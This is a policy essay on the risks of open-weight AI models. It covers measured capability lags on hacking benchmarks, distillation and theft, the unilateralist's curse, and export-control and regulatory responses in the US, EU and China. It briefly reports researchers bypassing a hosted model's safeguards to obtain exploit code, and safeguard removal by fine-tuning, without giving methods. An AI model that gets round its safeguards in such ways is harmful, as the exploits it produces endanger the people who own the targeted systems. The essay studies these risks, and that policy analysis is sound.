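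Suppose attackers misuse hosted models 200 times and private copies of open models 200 times. Hosts detect half of the cases on their servers, and investigators trace one in 50 of the cases involving private copies. The public record will then contain 100 cases involving hosted models and 4 involving private copies, although the true numbers are equal. These detection rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so a short list of known cases can't show that open models add little risk.

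### Biology: experiments in place of cases

For biological weapons, researchers mostly rely on uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. Kapoor and colleagues cited two from early 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI. Neither found that language models gave significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet alone. Both studies measured plans and written answers, so they could not show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

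In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus, using either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

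A trial of this size can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, the researchers would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was outscoring all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Such scores make the older trials a weaker guide to current models, though they do not prove that a novice could do the laboratory work.

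Most uplift studies compare people using AI with people using only the internet, but a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know what they would add to the models people already have. A trial could measure this by giving one group the best available open model and another group the new one, with safeguards removed from both. The difference would probably be smaller than in existing studies, so the trial would need many more participants, and it would take months that few developers seem willing to wait.

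Researchers can sometimes measure misuse of privately held copies of a model by asking victims. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers reported some experience with such images. Surveys like these include images made on private computers, but victims can rarely tell which model someone used.

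## How long one developer's restraint delays access

A developer that keeps its weights private withholds an ability from the public only until someone else publishes a model that has it. The capability lag is the time between a closed-weight model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. This lag limits how long the leading developers can delay public access by keeping their weights private.

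### A lag of four to seven months

To measure the lag, testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the closed model that scores about as well as the open one, and count the months between their releases. AISI did this for hacking in July 2026, using 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 required ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

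Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI also ran the models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

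Once an open model catches up, it can also make the ability much cheaper. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It had only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The study covers only hacking. AISI warned that the results do not predict how soon open models will match the big jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

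### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI later in July gave an early indication. K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 20 of the 41 flaws, they achieved the most serious result, which is running any code they chose. K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American services'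 filters, so these scores measure what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Nobody could tell from the results how many months K3 was behind the leaders, because no open model had caught up yet. As thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so in July people could say only that the lag would be more than three months.

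Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the company's own scores comparing it with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored about the same on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws (84.5 to 83.8), but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4 to 78.0). Mythos Preview had scored 57.2 on ExploitBench in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which suggests that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. But Z.ai used a different setup and pooled what its model achieved over three "revisions", which tends to raise the score.

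Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than double that of GLM-5.2. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

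| Open-weight model | What testers compared | Closed-weight model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Building complete attacks (Fasano and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |

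By Moonshot's own account, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least three months behind, partly because the company had filtered its training data.

### What the months leave out

The measured lag depends on the test, and it can seem to disappear on a test that both models find easy. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 and Mythos Preview at 92.9 on graduate-level science questions, but at 41.7 and 80.1 on rewriting programs in another programming language.

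The measured lag also starts when a company releases a closed model, though the company may have had it for months by then. Axios described some American developers slowing their releases in the summer of 2026 while Chinese developers went ahead with theirs. If a company waits three extra months before releasing a model, the measured lag shrinks by three months even though open developers are no faster.

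The gap in ability can widen even as the lag shortens. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, open models with an eight-month lag could handle tasks half as long as the leading models could. If the doubling time fell to four months and the lag to five, they could handle tasks only 42% as long. *On Kimi K3* similarly says that "the months are denser now", even though the lag has fallen.

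### Training gets cheaper

One reason other developers catch up is that the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to better chips and better training methods. They cite estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost every

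1 / (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 6.5 months.

If a leader spends L on training and a follower can afford only F, the follower has to wait for the cost to fall from L to F, which takes about

6.5 × log₂(L / F) months.

A company that can spend $250 million would match a $1 billion model after 13 months, and one with $500 million would match it after six and a half. By this formula, a lag of four to seven months means followers spend about half to two thirds as much as leaders. This is only a rough guide, because language models may not follow the trend in image recognition and leaders keep some of their methods secret. But if followers spend much less than that, they must also be catching up in other ways.

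Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given ability the access effect. The improvements that lower this cost also let the biggest spenders train better models, which the paper calls the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the leaders to keep reaching dangerous abilities first and smaller developers to follow. Withholding weights doesn't slow the fall in costs, but it makes followers wait until they can afford to train their own models. Publishing the weights would remove that wait.

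A developer can improve a model considerably without training a new one from scratch. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after publishing GLM-5.2. Because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, anyone else with enough skill and computing power could have tried to improve it the same way. A developer that publishes a moderately capable model may therefore shorten the wait for a dangerous one.

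### Distillation

A follower can also save effort through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable this way to improve K3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) raised the same possibility for GLM-5.2. Distillation probably explains only part of K3's performance. *On Kimi K3* says it clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story", and notes that K3's overall score exactly matched the earlier trend for Chinese models.

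Keeping a stronger model's weights private does not prevent distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which a paying customer can collect. Limiting who can use the model and what it will answer helps. The Decoder suggests that such limits are why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general programming. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain few examples of advanced hacking.

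This explanation is plausible but unproven. Some security researchers quoted in *On Kimi K3* doubted that a model could learn programming without also learning hacking, because the two overlap so much. They suspected that K3 was instead worse at complex reasoning. Even if the filters did hold K3 back, the delay was short. GLM-5.3 beat K3's ExploitBench score within a month, after further training that Z.ai says relied on trial and error in artificial practice environments.

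### Theft

Theft can end the lag at once, because a thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying for training or waiting for costs to fall. Stolen training methods are worth less, but in the calculation above, one that halves the cost of training would save a follower six and a half months.

A developer that holds back a dangerous model has to keep protecting its weights from theft. If there were a 2% chance each month that someone would steal and publish the weights, the chance of this happening within six months would be about 11%. A government that stole the model might prefer to keep it for its own use. The delay in public access would then look unchanged, even though a rival state already had the model's capabilities.

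### The most optimistic developer decides

Once several developers have models with the same dangerous ability, any one of them can undo the others' restraint by publishing its model's weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this. Everyone in its model wants what is best for the world, but each person judges separately whether an action would be good, and any one of them can take it. If they all follow their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best for the group, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

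Suppose publishing a model would do 10 units of net harm, and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 units. A developer will think publication beneficial only if it errs by more than 10 units in the optimistic direction, which happens about 5% of the time. With three independent developers, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

and with ten it is the 40% calculated earlier for developers with separate release rules. The typical developer is no more careless in the larger group. But the most optimistic of ten overestimates the value of publishing by about 9 units on average, compared with 5 for the most optimistic of three.

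Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner often pays too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that developers could make a similar adjustment.

In a simple example, three developers each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a release would be good, and good and bad are equally likely beforehand. One of them thinks a release would be good. Its decision matters only if the other two don't publish, and if they are following their own judgement, that means they both think a release would be bad. With one favourable judgement and two unfavourable ones, the chance that publishing is right is 25%, so the developer should hold back.

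But if every developer reasons this way, not publishing no longer shows what a developer thinks, and the argument for holding back no longer holds. The post's solution is for each developer with a favourable judgement to publish only some of the time, or about 15% of the time if there are 15 developers. The chance that someone publishes a harmful model is then a little over 40%, compared with almost 99% if they all follow their own judgement. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, but the developers would have to accept the result.

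*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle that people should defer to the group, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors, who proposed it, concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. People who act without general agreement sometimes do a lot of good. For example, Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems because one company had published a model that more cautious developers might have withheld. The objection is weaker when a mistake would be catastrophic and permanent.

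### Developers influence one another

The figures of 14% and 40% assume that developers make their mistakes independently. In practice, many use the same public tests and could all miss the same danger. Suppose each of ten developers still has a 5% chance of error, but four of those five percentage points come from a blind spot they share. The chance that at least one publishes falls from 40% to about 14%. But when the blind spot matters, none of the ten will notice the problem.

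Developers also react to one another's decisions. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Anthropic's restraint gave Z.ai a reason to publish GLM-5.3, or at least a good way to advertise it. One company's release can also lead to others, because under rules like DeepSeek's, it lowers the requirements for the next release.

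Commercial interest makes the problem worse than in the theoretical model, which assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world. A company that needs customers can publish an AI model it knows to be risky, and better information about the risk would not change its decision.

### How much time restraint buys

A developer's restraint delays access only until another developer with the same ability is willing to publish. The best example so far is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced about 20 weeks before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. That includes the two weeks by which Z.ai delayed the release. The 20 weeks also depended on OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability in the same month Mythos Preview was announced. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's weights, most of that time would have been lost.

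An open-weight developer with close rivals can delay access for much less time. Even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, the public would have had Moonshot's K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash sooner than that. If those models are about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have delayed public access to that level of hacking ability by about ten weeks at most.

The delay would be longer if Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all withheld their weights, because attackers would have to wait for a fourth developer. But the three would have to keep withholding them while costs fell and more companies became able to publish comparable models. Restraint is most dependable in the first months, when few developers can build such a model. Extending it would require an agreement or law that also binds developers abroad.

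These estimates come almost entirely from tests of hacking, where testers can score an attack automatically and compare many models. Nobody has measured the lag as carefully for biological weapons, even though defenders there need much longer than 20 weeks.

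## What law can reach before and after publication

A developer's voluntary restraint stops protecting anyone once a competitor publishes its own model's weights. A law can bind the competitor too, if the competitor is within the jurisdiction of the government that made it. Most laws that affect open-weight models apply to developers before release or to the companies that sell them chips and computing power, and very few cover copies that people have already downloaded.

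### Why American export rules stop at publication

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine when people need a licence to send goods, software or technology out of the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

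Export regulations exempt published information, so they generally stop applying to software once anyone can get it and pass it on, for example from a public website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The exemption also has a practical reason, since a licence covers particular recipients and a public download has no list of them. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

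In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote this exemption into the first American export rule for model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Open weights needed no licence. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had exceeded that threshold, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

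As a result, a company would generally have needed a licence to copy its closed weights to a data centre in Brazil, but could have published the same weights to the whole world without one. The level of ability at which weights needed a licence would also have risen with every stronger open release, much as DeepSeek's tiers do.

Companies never had to comply, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had not taken the formal steps to rescind it, so the rule was still on the books but unenforced. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to bring a case.

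Even full enforcement would not have restricted open weights, and the new administration did not want them restricted. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, opposed export controls on open-weight models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Ten months later, the same administration imposed export controls on two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and barred access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable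 way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to those models could try to repeat the test.

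Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used these letters for sales of chip technology to China, but never for anything as broad as access by every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and is hard to apply to a customer in Canada.

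Treating the use of a hosted model as an export was also new. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

Commerce could argue that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the version of a program that computers run as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

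On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which came back online the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the commerce secretary had confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

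The order had an immediate effect because Anthropic ran both models itself. It could switch them off, add a filter and switch them on again within 19 days. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the same order could at most have required it to delete its own download page.

The legal position is almost the reverse of the practical one. According to Harvard Law Review, giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology, so BIS has a stronger claim over unpublished weights than over the use of a hosted model. It loses that claim when the weights become public. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model whose users did not have to worry about borders.

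### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Under existing American law, the candidates include the developer's own servers before release and the supply of advanced chips.

Before release, the US Bureau of Industry and Security could tell an American developer that it needs a licence to give foreigners access to the weights. The developer would probably challenge this as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which American courts rarely allow. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights themselves, but that restricting their open release would still be a prior restraint. It also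 argues that an agency would need authority from Congress.

Courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued so that he could publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case is an imperfect guide to weights, because programmers can exchange ideas by reading source code but not by reading 2.8 trillion numbers.

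Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, get prompt court review of any ban, and prove that the film was unlawful. A release authority that followed these rules could still block a dangerous model, but it could not leave an application unanswered.

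Controls on chips apply earlier, before there are any weights to publish. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) issued an interim rule on the remote use of advanced AI chips, aimed at companies that rent, in a third country, chips they may not import. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese AI companies using American chips remotely.

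A chip rule can be enforced because a data centre is large, expensive and fixed in one place. But it slows the development of harmless models as much as dangerous ones. It also does little to limit the use of existing weights, since running or fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than training one. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed to hold China back, citing the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls.

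### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models in November 2026. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, officials considered several ways to discourage companies from using them, including security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not added open-weight developers to the list in response to the accusations of distillation.

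The newest idea is mandatory disclosure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported on 18 November that officials were considering making American companies that used Chinese models say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

| Tool | Whom it would bind | Effect on copies in use |
|---|---|---|
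| Entity List | Companies that supply the listed developer | None. Americans could still download and run the weights. |
| Limits on government purchases | Government agencies and their suppliers | Agencies would stop using the models, and other users could continue. |
| Mandatory disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | None directly, though some companies might switch. |
| Ban on a foreign adversary's technology | American users, hosts and download sites | Use would become illegal in the United States, but the copies would still work. |

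Experience suggests that putting a developer on the Entity List does not block American access to its technology, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes the list as a way to do that. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. It has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

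To ban the use of foreign model weights, the US government would need a power over imports. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 the department used it to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A ban on model weights could face an extra objection, because the order relies on a law that bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". A court would have to decide whether weights count.

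These proposals mainly address dependence on China and hidden security flaws, and only partly address misuse. 蕃新聞's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026) reports that two members of Congress wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere about their use of Chinese AI. Airbnb replied that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran any Chinese ones through approved American providers. A disclosure rule might embarrass a company like Airbnb into switching models, but ransomware gangs would ignore it.

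An article in Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews will have no force unless the government also bans models that fail them, including open ones. It acknowledges the usual objection that weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

### Europe's exemption for open models, and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to ask permission to publish weights, but it imposes duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts free and open-source models from both duties if the weights and basic information about the model are public. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

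Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model with downloadable weights does not qualify as free and open-source if its licence sets conditions based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, so K3 would probably not qualify.

The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The unenforced American rule set its line ten times higher. At about six operations per active weight per token, a model with K3's 104 billion active weights reaches the European line after

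10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens,

which is close to what developers of large models were using in 2025. It would need 160 trillion to reach the American one.

The EU AI Act gives open models no exemption above its systemic-risk threshold, because they can be just as dangerous as closed models and are harder to correct. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

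A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. They must also consider whether its safeguards would withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute it. The code suggests keeping the weights private at first as one precaution. For an open release, a signatory could not honestly count filters that run only on its own servers as safeguards. The code also ends the duty to guard the weights against theft once the developer publishes them.

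The transparency duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models take effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The best-known amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would delay a separate part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants.

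The Commission can fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of these orders would reach copies of open weights that users had already downloaded.

Legally, these duties also bind Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, and those whose models have systemic risk must appoint a representative there. But a company that only posts free weights on an American website has much less to lose by not complying than one with paying customers in Europe.

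### Rules in China and the American states

According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, China requires every AI service open to the public to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine or suspend a provider that breaks the rules.

The filing rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so it applies to DeepSeek's own app but not to a hospital in Kenya that runs DeepSeek's weights. A developer that offers its model both as a public service and as published weights has to satisfy the regulator about the service, which gives Beijing influence over the company without a specific rule on publishing weights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, treats flaws that spread through open-source models as a risk, but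 it is guidance and does not require developers to get approval for a release.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's call in July to encourage open source, because Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable in the same speech. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two goals. Its decision will matter more for open weights than anything Washington does to American developers, because most of the leading open models are Chinese.

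California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report on such a model before deploying it. The law counts letting other people copy or modify a model as deployment, so this requirement covers open weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All developers of these models, regardless of revenue, must report serious safety incidents to the state.

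California cannot use SB 53 to block a release, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, a small sum for such a company. The law therefore gives legal force to the kind of published rules that DeepSeek adopted voluntarily. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which also requires incident reports.

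SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would initially have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Supporters of open weights objected that nobody could do this after publishing the weights, and legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### Download sites, cloud hosts and the copies themselves

A few large websites distribute most open weights, so those sites are an obvious target for regulation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that stores other people's files must let anyone report illegal content. A site that knows about such content and leaves it up can become liable for it. But the Act does not require sites to search everything they store, and a model that can help with hacking is not illegal content unless another law makes it illegal.

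Legislators find that easier for models with no legitimate purpose. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contains an offence of possessing, making or supplying an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. An offence like this applies to each copy and to anyone who keeps one. Such a ban would not work for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the same weights can help an attacker exploit a flaw and a programmer fix it.

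Laws can also act on what people make with a model. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps victims regardless of which model someone used. There is no equivalent remedy for a cyberattack, which often does its harm before anyone can report it.

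Cloud companies could do more to prevent misuse than download sites, because they deal with customers for as long as a model runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train powerful models. A similar rule for companies that host open models could require account checks, logs and filters, restoring several of the controls that publication removes. It would also require careless hosts to adopt these controls, at least in the country that imposed it. An attacker could still use a host in another country or buy the hardware to run the model.

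The law can also treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer. The Commission's guidelines do so when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold makes sense for a company that builds a substantially new product, but removing safeguards takes far less compute. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the original training compute.

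The hardest task for the law is eliminating copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, a court orders them to delete it, and 99.9% obey. Ten copies remain, and any of their owners can upload the file again under another name. The people who ignored the order are also more likely than the rest to want the model for something illegal.

Prosecutors can still charge anyone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, since this is a crime with or without AI. But they have to identify the attacker first, and when the model runs on the attacker's own machine, there are no account records or chat logs to request from a provider.

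## How much central authority each approach needs

Downloaded copies of a model can't be recalled, so an authority regulating open models has to act before publication or control something other than the model. Every way of preventing misuse gives somebody power over others, although the debate often sounds like a choice between central control and none. The approaches differ in who holds that power, how often they use it, and how much of other people's activity they have to monitor.

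| Approach | Who decides | How often | Over how many actors | What they must see | Can they reverse a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | The company running the model, plus whoever stops others from publishing | At every request | Millions of users, and every capable developer | Prompts, answers and often identities | Usually. The host can restore an account, fix a filter or withdraw the model. |
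| Approval at release | A public agency or authorised testers | Once per model | Every developer able to train a dangerous model | The unpublished weights and test results | A refusal, yes. An approval, no. |
| Standards for training data and methods | A standards body and its inspectors | When writing the standard, then at each major training run | The same developers | Training data, filters and training records | Before publication, by retraining at great expense. Afterwards, no. |
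| Defences in society | Many bodies, such as health agencies, software companies and hospitals | Continually | Thousands of organisations | DNA orders, security flaws and signs of attack | Usually, though not the harm already done |

A policy that allows only hosted access requires two kinds of authority. The host decides which requests to allow, and somebody also has to prevent every other developer from publishing a comparable model. If 10 million people each send a hosted model 10 requests a day, its filters make 100 million decisions a day. If they wrongly block one request in 10,000, they turn away 10,000 harmless requests daily, but each mistake is small and the host can adjust the filters. An approver that reviews 40 models a year for release makes far fewer decisions, but it can never undo a wrong approval once the weights are published.

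Inspectors enforcing standards for training data would have to see more than approvers would, even though the standards sound milder than approval. An approver can test a finished model with only the weights and enough computing power, but checking what a developer filtered out also requires the training data, which developers guard closely, or a record of it.

Whoever writes the standard also decides what material is kept out of published models. Few people would object to removing material on making viruses more contagious, but a government could later use the same power to remove material on encryption or on a massacre it denies. Howard cites a warning from Narayanan and Kapoor that if only a handful of companies could build leading models, they would define the boundaries of acceptable speech and influence people's attitudes. A single compulsory list of forbidden subjects could give whoever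 writes it similar influence through open models, no matter who builds them.

Defences in society need the most decision-makers, but each decision-maker has narrow powers. For example, a health agency that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders has no power over what people ask a model. Howard would also require disclosure of any plan to connect an automated AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and safety checks before some kinds of connection. This would require inspectors for power stations and laboratories, but not for people's computers.

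### The argument that open weights need a stronger authority

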